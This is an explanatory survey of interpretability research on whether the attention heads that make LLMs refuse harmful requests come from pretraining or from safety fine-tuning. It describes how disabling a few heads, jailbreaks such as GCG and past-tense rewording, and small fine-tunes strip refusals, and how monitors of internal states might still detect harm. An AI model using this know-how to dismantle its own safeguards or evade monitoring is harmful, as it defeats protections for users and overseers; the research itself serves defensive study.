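# Whether safety-relevant attention heads come from pretraining or from alignment fine-tuning

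## What are safety-relevant attention heads, and what would it mean for them to come from pretraining?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. Companies that offer such a model as an assistant train it further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Most of these models are transformers, in which every layer contains multiple attention heads, small units that carry information from one position in the text to another. A safety head is an attention head whose removal or disturbance makes a safety-trained model refuse fewer harmful requests. In *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) searched for such heads in Llama-2-7b-chat, an assistant model from Meta with 1,024 heads (32 in each of 32 layers).

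A model first learns to predict text in a long stage called pretraining, and is trained to refuse afterwards. A head that helps the finished assistant refuse may therefore have acquired that function during pretraining or during the later training. Telling these cases apart requires some knowledge of what a head does.

### One harmful request, step by step

*From Detection to Refusal* (Chu, Sun and Weng, 2026) pairs the request "Explain how to make a bomb using everyday items" with a harmless version that replaces "bomb" with "model".

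Software first splits the request into tokens (words or parts of words) and looks up a vector, a long list of numbers, for each one. That vector starts off the residual stream at its position. Every layer then adds something to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as simply the sum of the starting vector and everything the earlier layers have put out. Leaving out some normalisation, one layer does this to the vector $x_i$ at position $i$:

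$$\tilde{x}_i = x_i + \mathrm{Attn}(x_1, \dots, x_i), \qquad x_i^{\text{next}} = \tilde{x}_i + \mathrm{MLP}(\tilde{x}_i)$$

The attention part of the layer uses every position up to $i$, while the MLP, the feed-forward part, uses only position $i$.

Attn is a sum over the layer's heads, which work in parallel. Each head has four sets of weights. The query and key weights choose where to look: the head compares a query vector at the current position with a key vector at each position so far, and turns the matches into shares $A_{ij}$ that add up to one. The value and output weights, $W_V$ and $W_O$, choose what to copy from there. The head's output at position $i$ is then

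$$h_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij} \, W_V x_j$$

Elhage and colleagues stress that what a head attends to is separable from what it copies. For example, a head that attends mostly to "bomb" might pass on information about weapons. With different value weights, it could attend to the same word but pass on that it is a noun.

An MLP consists of neurons, each of which reads the stream at one position and writes a fixed vector back, scaled by how strongly the neuron responds. Chu and colleagues point out that a neuron therefore can't compare tokens, so it can't pick out the harmful word in a request. It can respond strongly to a signal that a head has already delivered. Any information about "bomb" in the stream at the last position got there through attention in some layer.

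After the final layer, the model converts the vector at the last position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. If the most likely token is "I" (as in "I cannot"), the model will probably refuse, whereas "Sure" means it probably won't. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again for the next one.

In a chat, the last position is a marker token rather than the word "items", because a chat template wraps the request in tokens that close the user's turn and open the assistant's. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) call the markers after the request post-instruction tokens in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They take their measurements there because the model has processed the whole request but has not yet started its answer.

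### Base models, aligned models and refusal

A base model is a language model after pretraining and before any instruction or safety training. It treats an instruction as text to continue, as a side-by-side example in *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) illustrates. Given the bomb request, it might write a second request in the same style, or a recipe. An aligned model is a base model that a developer has trained further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests.

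Post-training covers all training after pretraining. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example conversations, which can include refusals. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of answers and shifts the model towards the preferred answer in each pair. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes answers, each answer is scored, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score may come from a second model trained on human comparisons, or from a fixed rule that checks whether the answer is right. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes a recipe that uses SFT, DPO and rule-checked RL in that order, but other developers order the stages differently. As *Large Language Models* (2026) notes, all of these methods change the model's weights, unlike putting examples in the prompt.

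A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights. Developers have published a checkpoint after every training stage for a few model families, including OLMo and Apertus. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) uses these checkpoints to identify the stage at which a behaviour changed. For most families, only the base model and the final aligned model are public.

Refusals tend to contain stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI", so researchers often count refusals by searching for those phrases. But an answer without them may be harmful or may be gibberish, so Arditi and colleagues also use a separate classifier to judge whether each answer is safe. Many researchers report the share of harmful requests that a model answers, which they call the attack success rate (ASR) even when no attack is involved.

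The same paper defines the refusal direction. Run the model on a set of harmful instructions and a set of harmless ones, average the residual stream over each set at one layer and one post-instruction position, and subtract:

$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}$$

This gives one candidate vector per layer and position. Arditi and colleagues keep the one that works best on separate prompts for switching refusal both off and on. They switch refusal on by adding $r$ to the stream during a harmless request, and off by removing the stream's component along $r$ at every layer and position: $x' = x - \hat{r}\hat{r}^{\top}x$, where $\hat{r}$ is $r$ scaled to length one. Every head and every MLP can add to the stream along this direction, so a result about the direction doesn't by itself show that any particular head is involved.

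### Recognising harm and acting on it

To refuse the bomb request, a model has to carry the information that the request is harmful to the place where the answer forms, and then use that information to make words of refusal more probable. A model could distinguish "bomb" from "model" and still give instructions if nothing connects that distinction to a refusal.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, designed a test to distinguish recognising harm from refusing. They append the question "Could this user prompt cause harm?" to the request and ask for "Certainly" or "No". A model that recognises harm normally opens with a refusal, but here it should answer "Certainly", so a push towards recognising harm and a push towards refusing should produce opposite answers. They also measure at the last token of the request and the last token of the whole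 prompt, because the first may reflect harmfulness and the second the decision to refuse.

A head may take part in either step, and Chu and colleagues define a type of head for each. A harmful detection head shifts its attention towards the token that makes a request harmful. To score a head, they take the attention from the last prompt token to "bomb" in the harmful sentence, subtract the attention to "model" in the harmless one, and average the difference over many such pairs. A refusal head's output pushes the residual stream towards refusing. Its score is the dot product of its output during a refusal and a refusal direction. Chu and colleagues compute that direction from the generated answers, while Arditi and colleagues compute theirs from the prompt, so the two directions are different vectors.

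The detection score measures only where a head attends. A head could attend to "bomb" and copy something with no bearing on refusal. "Safety head" is looser than either term, since disturbing a head can make the model refuse less often whichever step the head belongs to.

Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, make a similar distinction between recognition and action for whole attention layers and MLPs. To measure recognition, they train a linear probe (a simple classifier) to tell harmful from harmless prompts using only what one attention layer or MLP adds to the stream. To measure action, they use refusal writing, which is how much that addition raises the scores of refusing words relative to complying ones. Each attention layer in Llama-2-7b-chat has 32 heads, so a layer's result could come from one head or from all of them together.

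### Ablation, patching and weight swaps

Ablation means disabling a component to see what changes. A common way to ablate a head is to replace its output with zeros or with its average over many prompts. Zhou and colleagues instead shrink some of the head's weights. Shrinking the query or key weights makes the head attend equally to all the tokens so far, so "bomb" gets no more attention than "using". Shrinking the value weights doesn't change where the head attends, but it weakens the information the head copies from those tokens.

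Ablation can understate a head's importance when the model has a backup for that head. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn about these backup heads, which do little in normal operation and take over when another head fails.

Activation patching replaces a component's output on one prompt with its output on another. To test a head with the earlier pair of sentences, we run the aligned model on the "model" sentence, save the head's output, and paste it into a run on the "bomb" sentence. If refusal becomes less likely, the head's original output carried information about the difference between the two sentences that the refusal depended on. Pasting in the other direction, from "bomb" into "model", tests whether the head's output is enough to cause refusal. The two tests can disagree. If refusal requires signals from two heads at once, replacing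 either signal stops the refusal, but supplying only one to the harmless run doesn't cause it. If either head's signal is enough alone, supplying one causes refusal, but replacing one doesn't stop it.

The saved output can also come from a different checkpoint. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) calls this cross-model activation patching. Researchers run the fine-tuned model and the base model on the same prompt, then insert a component's output from one into the other.

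A weight swap replaces some weights of one checkpoint with the corresponding weights of another. Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, attribute any difference in behaviour to the transplanted weights, because the two models have the same architecture. They add that this shows where safety-relevant information is stored but leaves open how the model computes with it. A shared architecture isn't quite enough, though. Laubrock, who joins the lower layers of one checkpoint to the upper layers of another, justifies this by the fact that both descend from the same pretrained weights. If two models had started from different random weights, there would be no reason to expect them to use the residual stream in compatible ways.

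An attention head moved from a base model into an aligned model gets its input from the aligned model's earlier layers, so it may behave differently than it did in the base model.

### Four possible histories

In one sense, every safety head comes from pretraining. The architecture fixes the number of heads before training begins, and they start with random weights. Ordinary post-training adjusts the heads' weights but adds no new heads. For example, the base model Llama-2-7b has the same 1,024 heads as its chat version. The question is therefore what function a safety head had in the base model.

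Prakash and colleagues asked the same question about a skill unrelated to safety, keeping track of which object is in which box. They asked whether a fine-tuned model used the base model's heads for this, improved versions of those heads, or additional ones. For a safety head, there are four possibilities.

- It is *inherited* if it did the same job in the base model.
- It is *strengthened* if it did the same job there, but more weakly.
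- It is *repurposed* if it was active there in another job. A head that links a verb to its object would attend to "bomb" after "make" anyway, and training could teach later layers to treat its output as a cue for refusing.
- It is *new* if it had no comparable effect there.

The last two are hard to tell apart, because calling a head repurposed requires knowing what it did before fine-tuning, and nobody knows this for most heads. The answer may also differ by role. For example, a model could inherit its detection heads from pretraining but develop its refusal heads during fine-tuning.

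| History | The head's effect in the base model | Base weights put back into that head of the aligned model | Models trained separately from one base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherited | Same job, similar strength | Refusal hardly changes | Share the head |
| Strengthened | Same job, weaker | Refusal falls part of the way | Mostly share it, at differing strengths |
| Repurposed | Active in another job | Refusal falls if training changed the head; hardly changes if training changed what surrounds it | May share it, if the old job lends itself to the new one |
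| New | No comparable effect | Refusal falls | Share it only if their training happened to favour the same head |

None of the three tests settles the matter alone. If a base model rarely refuses, ablating a head may not noticeably reduce refusals even when the head already picks out the harmful word, so it is better to measure the head's attention or output. If refusal survives a swap, the head may be inherited, but it may also have been repurposed by changes elsewhere in the model, or another component may do the same job. Sharing is also limited evidence, because two training runs that start from identical weights and use similar data could well settle on the same head for a job it didn't do in the base model. Inheritance is well supported when the head shows the effect in the base model and the effect survives the swap. If the head is shared but shows no effect in the base model, that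 suggests either repurposing or two runs learning the same new function.

### Why the origin matters

Laubrock describes the superficial alignment hypothesis, an influential view that models gain their knowledge in pretraining and that post-training mainly teaches them a format and style of response. In the closing discussion of their post *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao and colleagues ask a parallel question about safety, whether alignment teaches models surface refusals or a deeper understanding of harm.

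Where the detection heads come from affects what an attack might remove. If they are inherited from pretraining and refusal training only connected them to refusal, an attacker has to break that connection, with a cleverly worded prompt or a little more fine-tuning. The heads may well still detect harm after the attack, and a monitor reading the model's internal states could pick up that signal. Weng and colleagues raise this possibility when they suggest that the fragile part may be the computation that turns recognition into refusal. If refusal training built the detection heads itself, undoing that training could also remove the signal the monitor relies on.

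A safety head inherited from pretraining isn't necessarily weak, however. If the model also relies on it for ordinary text prediction, it might be harder to remove without damaging the model than a head that serves only refusal. Inheritance would also mean that pretraining matters more to safety than its usual description as the stage before alignment suggests. A developer who removes harmful material from the pretraining text might then be removing some of what the model needs to recognise a harmful request.

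## How are these heads found, and do different methods pick the same ones?

To trace a safety head back to the base model, researchers first have to find it in the aligned one. They either disable heads and check whether the model refuses less often, or leave the model intact and measure what each head attends to or outputs. The resulting lists of heads differ a good deal. This matters for the question of origins because some of the listed heads may play no part in refusal.

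### Disabling heads one at a time

In 2024 Zhou and colleagues introduced the Safety Head Important Score, or Ships. They give the aligned model a harmful query $q$ and record the probability of every possible next token. Then they disable one head $h$ and record the probabilities again. The score is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

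$$\mathrm{Ships}(q, h) = \sum_v p(v) \log \frac{p(v)}{p_{\setminus h}(v)}$$

Here $v$ runs over the vocabulary, $p$ is the intact model's distribution and $p_{\setminus h}$ is the distribution with head $h$ disabled. Suppose the intact model gives "I" a probability of 0.95 and "Sure" 0.05. If disabling a head changes these probabilities to 0.94 and 0.06, the score is about 0.001. If disabling it changes them to 0.5 each, the score is about 0.49.

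KL divergence measures only how much the model's output distribution changes, so a head gets a high score whether disabling it makes the model answer a harmful query, babble, or refuse in different words. Zhou and colleagues argue that refusals of different harmful queries are so alike that any departure from the usual distribution suggests a move towards answering. They check this by disabling the top-scoring head for each query and letting the model generate 128 tokens.

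On three sets of harmful requests, this raised the average ASR of Llama-2-7b-chat from 0.04 to 0.64. In Vicuna-7b, a chat model that other developers fine-tuned from the same base, it rose from 0.27 to 0.55. One head's altered weights make up about 0.006% of the model.

The size of the effect depends on the prompt format and the scoring rule. The 0.64 comes from a plain query-and-answer layout, which Zhou and colleagues chose to avoid bringing in anything the model had learned about its own chat template. With Llama-2's official template and system prompt, the intact model answered none of the requests, and ablation raised the ASR to a little over 0.3. They count an output as a refusal if it contains any phrase from a long list, which includes "However" and "illegal", and they count very short or repetitive outputs as harmless. This keeps most gibberish out of the ASR, but a fluent, useless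 answer would still count as a success.

### From single queries to groups of heads

The top-scoring head can change from one query to the next, so Zhou and colleagues also built a version of Ships for a whole dataset. They run every harmful query through the model, take the residual stream at the top layer, and stack these vectors as the rows of a matrix $M$. A singular value decomposition, $M = U \Sigma V^{\top}$, then extracts the main patterns in how the queries are arranged relative to one another. The first $r$ columns of $U$ hold the strongest patterns. Disabling a head gives a new matrix $U'$, and the score adds up the principal angles between the two sets of columns:

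$$\mathrm{Ships}(Q, h) = \sum_{k=1}^{r} \phi_k, \qquad \phi_k = \cos^{-1} \sigma_k\!\left(U_r^{\top} U'_r\right)$$

where $\sigma_k$ is the $k$-th singular value. If the head makes no difference to the patterns, every angle is zero. Nothing in this formula refers to refusal. A head that rearranges the representations of harmful queries for some unrelated reason would score just as well, so the connection to safety again rests on measuring the ASR afterwards.

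Heads may also work together, so the Safety Attention Head Attribution Algorithm, or Sahara, searches for groups. It starts with an empty group. In each round, it tries adding each head in turn, disables the whole trial group, computes the dataset-level score, and keeps the head that gives the highest score. Zhou and colleagues usually stop at five heads or fewer. This greedy search takes about 6 GPU hours, compared with an estimated 850 for methods that generate full answers, but it can miss a pair of heads that matter only in combination.

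Disabling a group of three heads in Llama-2-7b-chat raised the ASR to 0.72. With larger groups, the ASR tended to fall again because the model began to write nonsense. Zhou and colleagues also disabled each of the 1,024 heads individually and found that only a few made much difference. Head 26 in layer 2, very early in the network, had the largest effect.

### Two ablations that disagree

All the results above come from flattening a head's attention, so that it attends equally to every token so far. When Zhou and colleagues shrink the head's output instead, the picture changes. These are the changes in ASR, averaged over groups of one to five heads:

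| Model and how the heads were chosen | Benchmark | Attention flattened | Output shrunk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat, whole dataset | MaliciousInstruct | +0.68 | +0.02 |
| | JailbreakBench | +0.63 | 0.00 |
| Llama-2-7b-chat, per query | MaliciousInstruct | +0.46 | +0.22 |
| | JailbreakBench | +0.50 | +0.30 |
| Vicuna-7b, whole dataset | MaliciousInstruct | +0.11 | +0.13 |
| | JailbreakBench | +0.33 | +0.08 |
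| Vicuna-7b, per query | MaliciousInstruct | +0.20 | +0.15 |
| | JailbreakBench | +0.33 | +0.10 |

Zhou and colleagues used each ablation, flattening and shrinking, to score heads as well as to disable them. In Llama-2-7b-chat, the two resulting top-10 lists barely overlap, so the figures in each table row probably describe largely different heads. The flattening lists are also fairly stable across datasets, while the shrinking lists vary.

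They think safety heads extract information, so a head with flattened attention can no longer single out the harmful part of a request, and the model misses it. They suggest that shrinking does so little because the model has redundant parameters, so a head's influence can persist after the head is gone. This fits with the backup heads that Heimersheim and Nanda describe.

But the difference could also be an artifact of flattening. Shrinking a head's output nearly removes the head, and refusal survives. Flattening its attention keeps the head running but makes it write something it would never normally write. For example, a head might usually put nearly all its attention on the first token and copy almost nothing from there. Shrinking its output would change very little, but flattening its attention would make it add a blend of the whole prompt to the stream, which may disrupt later layers.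 The head would then get a high safety score even though it had never contributed to a refusal.

This problem also arises in other ablations. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that even zero is an arbitrary value, since it isn't necessarily neutral to the model. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) separates the damage from losing the information a component carried from "spoofing", where the replacement value misleads the rest of the model. It proposes substituting the constant that does the least damage. Any additional damage from another input-independent replacement is then entirely spoofing. Flattened attention still varies with the request, so the proof doesn't directly apply to it, but flattening could also mislead the rest of the model.

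When Zhou and colleagues flattened the safety heads in Llama-2-7b-chat, its scores on five general reasoning and reading tasks fell only a little. This is some evidence that flattening damages something fairly specific to refusal rather than crudely disrupting the model. The contrast between the two ablations isn't universal, since they do about equally well on MaliciousInstruct in Vicuna.

A cleaner test would be to take one head that scores highly under flattening and replace its output with either its average output over many requests or its output on a matching harmless request. If the model still refused, that would suggest that disturbing the head disrupts refusal even though the head doesn't normally contribute to it, unless another part of the model had compensated. Such a head would have no refusal function, so the four possible histories (inherited, strengthened, repurposed, new)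 wouldn't really apply to it.

### Heads that write towards refusal

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, select heads without disabling anything. They take the refusal direction $r$ as Arditi and colleagues define it, run a harmful prompt, and measure how much of each head's output at the last token lies along that direction:

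$$s_h = \frac{|o_h \cdot r|}{\lVert r \rVert}$$

where $o_h$ is the vector the head adds to the residual stream. The bars around the numerator discard the sign, so a head that pushes strongly against refusal ranks as high as one that pushes towards it.

In Llama-2-7b-chat, four heads (0 and 1 in layer 12, 0 and 30 in layer 16) ranked among the top 50 for all 50 harmful prompts tested. Most of the high-scoring heads are in the middle and later layers. Huang and colleagues note that Zhou and colleagues had instead found heads in early layers of the same model.

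The methods can disagree because projection measures only a head's direct contribution to refusal, while ablation also measures indirect contributions and any disruption that ablation itself causes. For example, a head in layer 2 can pass on the information that the request mentions a bomb without writing anything along the refusal direction. Later components may need that information to write along that direction, so disabling the head could stop a refusal even though its projection would be close to zero.

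*Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) tries to include early heads in the same framework. It carries the refusal direction backwards through each head's value and output weights to find the input direction that the head would turn into output along the refusal direction. It then sums these input directions over a layer's heads and repeats the step in the layer below using the sum. This measures only a head's potential contribution, because the calculation leaves out the attention pattern and so doesn't show whether the head attends to anything relevant on a given prompt.

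Where the top heads lie also depends on the model. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) scores heads against a direction common to refusals for safety and refusals for lack of knowledge. The top heads are in the last fifth of the layers in its Llama and Qwen models, but are spread from about 12% to 60% of the way through the layers in its Gemma model.

Huang and colleagues test their selection by silencing the top heads' outputs and having a separate classifier judge the answers. Harmful answers become much more common, but this takes more than one or two heads. In their example, Llama-3 gives in to a request about poisoning after 50 heads are silenced. At around 200 heads, the outputs become very short or incoherent. With 200 heads silenced, their Qwen model instead apologized for not understanding the question in 46% of its responses. A count of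 refusal phrases would probably have recorded those as refusals.

### Searching for heads and neurons together

In *SafeSeek*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) attach an on/off switch to every head and every MLP neuron instead of scoring heads individually. They train the switches by gradient descent on 100 examples to find a small set of components that refuses by itself, and a large remainder that keeps the model's other abilities but no longer refuses.

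In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, switching off 3.03% of heads and 0.79% of neurons raised the ASR from 0.8% to 96.9%. When Yu and colleagues searched only neurons, switching off 0.32% of them was enough to reach 96.1%. When they searched only heads, switching off 8.89%, or about 91 of 1,024, raised the ASR to just 60.2% and lowered the score on a general knowledge test by ten points. Yu and colleagues define a neuron as any output unit of a weight matrix, which can include units inside the attention heads, so the neuron-only result doesn't show that refusals can be removed without altering the heads. The heads-only result seems at odds with the result from flattening a single head in Llama-2-7b-chat. The models and search methods differ, but one would expect this contrast if flattening a head does more than remove it.

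There is one partial comparison between Sahara and a quite different technique, circuit tracing. In *ASGuard*, Park, Park and Kang (2025) reran Sahara on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found high-scoring heads in both early and late layers. They also traced circuits by estimating how much each connection between components contributes to the difference between a harmful request in the present tense and the same request in the past tense, which the model is more likely to answer.

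Heads that appeared in the circuits whether or not the change of tense worked were often on the Sahara list too, but heads that appeared only when it worked (the tense-specific heads) seldom were. Park and colleagues give no figure for the overlap and leave measuring it to future work. Setting the outputs of the tense-specific heads to zero lowered the attack success rate for past-tense requests from 42% to 29%, the opposite of the effect of disabling safety heads.

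### Detection heads and refusal heads

Chu and colleagues avoid lumping everything together as "safety heads" by giving detection and refusal separate scores. They had introduced both types of head in an earlier workshop paper, *How to Make LLMs Safer?*. In *From Detection to Refusal*, they use 51 pairs of prompts of equal length, such as the bomb and model requests. Let $T$ be the positions where the prompts in a pair differ, and let $A_h(x)[-1, t]$ be the attention that head $h$ pays from the last token of prompt $x$ to position $t$. The detection score is

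$$D_h = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|T|} \sum_{t \in T} \Big( A_h(x_{\text{harm}})[-1, t] - A_h(x_{\text{neut}})[-1, t] \Big)\right]$$

averaged over all the pairs. A head that gives 30% of its attention to "bomb" and 5% to "model" scores 0.25 on that pair.

For the refusal score, the model first answers both prompts. At each layer $\ell$, Chu and colleagues average the residual stream over the tokens of each answer and subtract:

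$$d_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\bar{x}_\ell(y_{\text{harm}}) - \bar{x}_\ell(y_{\text{neut}})\right]$$

Here $y_{\text{harm}}$ is normally a refusal and $y_{\text{neut}}$ a helpful answer. They then average what head $h$ in that layer writes while the model produces the refusal, $\bar{o}_h(y_{\text{harm}})$, and take the dot product:

$$c_h = \mathbb{E}\left[\bar{o}_h(y_{\text{harm}}) \cdot d_\ell\right]$$

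This score is signed, so a head that works against refusal scores below zero. But a refusal differs from a set of instructions in tone and length as well as in declining the request, and the direction $d_\ell$ will partly reflect those differences in tone and length.

Chu and colleagues apply the same dot product to MLP neurons and call the highest-scoring ones safety neurons. The detection heads are mostly in early and middle layers, while the refusal heads and safety neurons are in later layers. When Chu and colleagues repeated the selection on random subsets of 80% of the pairs, they got mostly the same refusal heads. The average overlap between two selections (shared heads as a fraction of all heads in either) ranged from 0.79 to 0.97 across six models. Their stability table has no overlap figure for detection heads.

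The detection score covers only where a head attends. For three of the models, Chu and colleagues therefore also measure how far the detection heads' output points along the refusal direction at the end of the prompt. In Llama-2-7b-chat, the average is 0.065 for harmful requests, 0.017 for harmless requests written to look harmful, and 0.006 for school maths problems. The order is the same in the other two models. These heads seem to respond more to harm, or something closely correlated with it, than to alarming words or difficult questions.

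### Patching detection heads

To test whether detection heads feed refusal heads, Chu and colleagues patch the output of the detection heads alone between the two prompts of a pair. They record $R$, the refusal heads' contribution to the refusal direction. The forward effect comes from pasting the harmless output into the harmful run, and the backward effect from pasting the harmful output into the harmless run. Each is a share of the normal gap between the runs:

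$$\text{forward} = \frac{R_{\text{harm}} - R_{\text{harm} \leftarrow \text{neut}}}{R_{\text{harm}} - R_{\text{neut}}}, \qquad \text{backward} = \frac{R_{\text{neut} \leftarrow \text{harm}} - R_{\text{neut}}}{R_{\text{harm}} - R_{\text{neut}}}$$

| Aligned model | Forward effect | Backward effect |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3 (8B) | 0.7% | 18.2% |
| LLaMA2 (7B) | 30.3% | 65.5% |
| Mistral (7B) | 34.6% | 70.6% |
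| Guanaco (7B) | 31.1% | 39.4% |
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | 31.3% | 51.5% |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 19.5% | 59.8% |

Patching gives better evidence than ablation that the two types of head are connected. The pasted output is one the heads produce on an ordinary prompt, so unnatural values are less likely to disrupt the model. Everything before the patch also stays the same, so a common cause further upstream can't explain the change.

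The backward effect is larger in every model. In LLaMA2, adding the harm signal to a harmless run closes about two thirds of the gap, but removing it from a harmful run eliminates less than a third. This is probably because other components also carry information about harm, so the refusal heads still get much of it without the detection heads' signal. If so, detection heads contribute to refusal but aren't strictly necessary for it, at least in the five models where the forward effect is sizeable.

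LLaMA3 is the exception. Chu and colleagues note that its gap between the two runs is much smaller to begin with, and suggest that its route from detection to refusal is more diffuse or partly bypasses these heads. It still depends heavily on the identified components taken together. Zeroing the top 1% of detection heads, refusal heads and safety neurons cut its rate of safe responses from 75% to 2% under GCG, an automated attack that appends an optimised string to the request. The same treatment cut LLaMA2's rate from 54% to 40%.

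The patching experiment supports a link between the two groups of heads, but it measures only the refusal heads' output. The evidence that this output leads to a written refusal comes from other experiments, such as this ablation under attack.

Zhou et al., Huang et al. and Chu et al. all studied Llama-2-7b-chat, but there appears to be no published head-by-head comparison of their three lists. The flattening method could share some heads with the detection score, since both find heads in early layers, and the projection method could share some with the refusal score, but these are guesses based on the layers the papers report.

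### Which scores work in a base model?

Most of these methods assume a model that refuses, but base models seldom do. Some of the scores are more informative than others on base models.

| Score | What it needs | Use in a base model |
|---|---|---|
| Ships (Zhou and colleagues) | A model whose normal response is to refuse | Computable, but a high score may reflect any change in the continuation |
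| Projection onto $r$ (Huang and colleagues) | A direction that controls refusal | Computable with the base model's own harmful–harmless difference, which may not control refusal there |
| Refusal score (Chu and colleagues) | Answers that refuse | Needs refusals from elsewhere, such as ones the aligned model wrote |
| Detection score (Chu and colleagues) | Paired prompts and attention patterns | Directly computable |

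The detection score is therefore the natural one to compare across checkpoints. Chu and colleagues take the top 3% of heads, but this selects 3% of the heads in any model, even one with random weights, so a comparison should use the scores themselves. It should also include control pairs that swap one harmless word for another. Without them, a head that favours rare or informative words could be mistaken for a harm detector.

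The last token also complicates comparisons between base and aligned models, because in a chat prompt it is a template marker, which may mean little to a base model. Weng and colleagues measure their aligned models at the point where the answer begins, using each model's chat template, and their base models at the final input token. A difference between the two measurements may therefore come partly from the prompt format.

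Weng and colleagues make the widest comparison of this kind, with 18 pairs of base and aligned models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, but they measure whole attention layers and MLPs rather than individual heads. Chu and colleagues test only instruction-tuned models and do not establish how the circuit changes with further training. No study appears to have computed detection scores for each head in a base model, though this would require only the 51 prompt pairs and a public checkpoint.

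## Do models trained from the same base end up with the same safety heads?

Different teams trained Llama-2-7b-chat and Vicuna-7b from the same base model, Llama-2-7b. If refusal depends on the same heads in both, those heads may already have had that role in the base model. Zhou and colleagues offer this comparison as evidence that pretraining matters to safety, along with an experiment that puts the base model's attention weights into the chat model.

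### The overlap between Llama-2-7b-chat and Vicuna

Zhou and colleagues scored the heads of both models with the dataset-level version of Ships, which measures how much disabling a head changes a model's representations of harmful queries. Using the MaliciousInstruct queries, they disabled heads in two ways, by flattening their attention and by shrinking their output, and compared the ten highest-scoring heads in each model. They report a "significant overlap" with both methods and show it in a diagram, but they give no count or statistical test in the text.

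It helps to know how many shared heads would be surprising. Each model has 1,024 heads, so if both lists of ten were random draws, the expected number of shared heads would be

$$\frac{10 \times 10}{1024} \approx 0.1$$

and the probability of sharing at least one would be

$$1 - \binom{1014}{10} \Big/ \binom{1024}{10} \approx 0.09$$

Two or more shared heads would turn up about 0.4% of the time, and three or more about once in 13,000.

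Random draws from the whole model set a low bar, though, because high-scoring heads may cluster in certain layers. If both lists came from the same eight layers, which hold 256 heads, the chance of at least one shared head would be about a third, and the chance of three or more would be about 0.5%. A single shared head would therefore mean very little, but three or more would be hard to attribute to luck on either assumption. A significant overlap presumably means more than one head, so chance probably doesn't explain it.

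Within Llama-2-7b-chat, by contrast, the heads found by the flattening ablation barely overlap with those found by the shrinking ablation. The overlap is therefore greater between two models under the same ablation than between two ablations of one model, so what models from the same base appear to share depends heavily on the ablation used.

### What else could produce the overlap

Zhou and colleagues infer that pretraining shapes some of a model's safety capability, and that models with the same base are likely to develop comparable safety mechanisms. The models' safety heads could overlap even if those heads had no safety function before fine-tuning.

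Two training runs that start from identical weights could each have adapted the same head for safety. For example, a head that already carried the main noun of a request to the last position could appear on both models' lists of safety heads even though the base model never used it to recognise harm. A shared head could therefore have been repurposed in both models, or its safety role could even be entirely new in both.

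The overlap might also have little to do with safety. The dataset-level score doesn't measure refusal, so a head that later layers need to process any prompt would score highly in every descendant of Llama-2-7b, including one fine-tuned only on arithmetic. The ablation results tie the top heads to refusal in Llama-2-7b-chat, but much less so in Vicuna, where flattening them raised the ASR on MaliciousInstruct far less. Vicuna answers more harmful requests before ablation, but its ASR could still have risen much more.

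The overlap between the two models' safety heads is hard to interpret with either ablation. If flattening a head disrupts later layers, it would probably do so in both models, because the disruption depends on weights that both got from the base model. Shrinking mostly avoids this problem, but shrinking the dataset-level heads barely changed the attack success rate in Llama-2-7b-chat. The lists produced by shrinking may therefore overlap on heads that refusal hardly depends on, at least in that model.

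### The comparisons that are missing

The obvious next step is to score the base model, Llama-2-7b. The dataset-level score uses only the model's representations of the queries, so it works on a model that doesn't refuse. If the base model's top ten heads were quite different, the shared heads would seem to come from fine-tuning. If they were the same, harmless queries could then be scored to check whether those heads respond to harm or matter for queries in general.

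Researchers could also prompt the base model to refuse before disabling heads, which would test the heads' effect on actual refusals. Zhou and colleagues found that Llama-2-7b refuses nearly all harmful queries when its prompt contains safety instructions and a few example exchanges. However, they advise against using such prompts when searching for safety heads, because the search may also pick up heads that the model uses to learn from its prompt.

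A comparison with an unrelated base would give a better estimate of chance overlap than random draws do. Llama-3.1-8B also has 32 layers of 32 heads, but Meta pretrained it separately. Heads within a layer are numbered arbitrarily (shuffling them along with their weights doesn't change what the model computes), so head 26 in one model doesn't correspond to head 26 in the other. If the top ten heads of a Llama-3.1 chat model overlapped with those of Llama-2-7b-chat, the only explanations would be luck or a tendency for high-scoring heads to be in the same layers in both models. Zhou and colleagues report neither this comparison nor scores for the base model.

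### One base, three training objectives

Llama-2-7b-chat and Vicuna differ in their training data, their training methods and much else. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) removed most of these differences by training their own models. They trained the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B in three ways each.

In SFT, the model imitated example answers. In reasoning-augmented SFT (Ra-SFT), the example answers also came with an explanation of why the request was safe or harmful. The third method, odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO), used pairs of answers and raised the odds of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Every training run updated all the model's weights.

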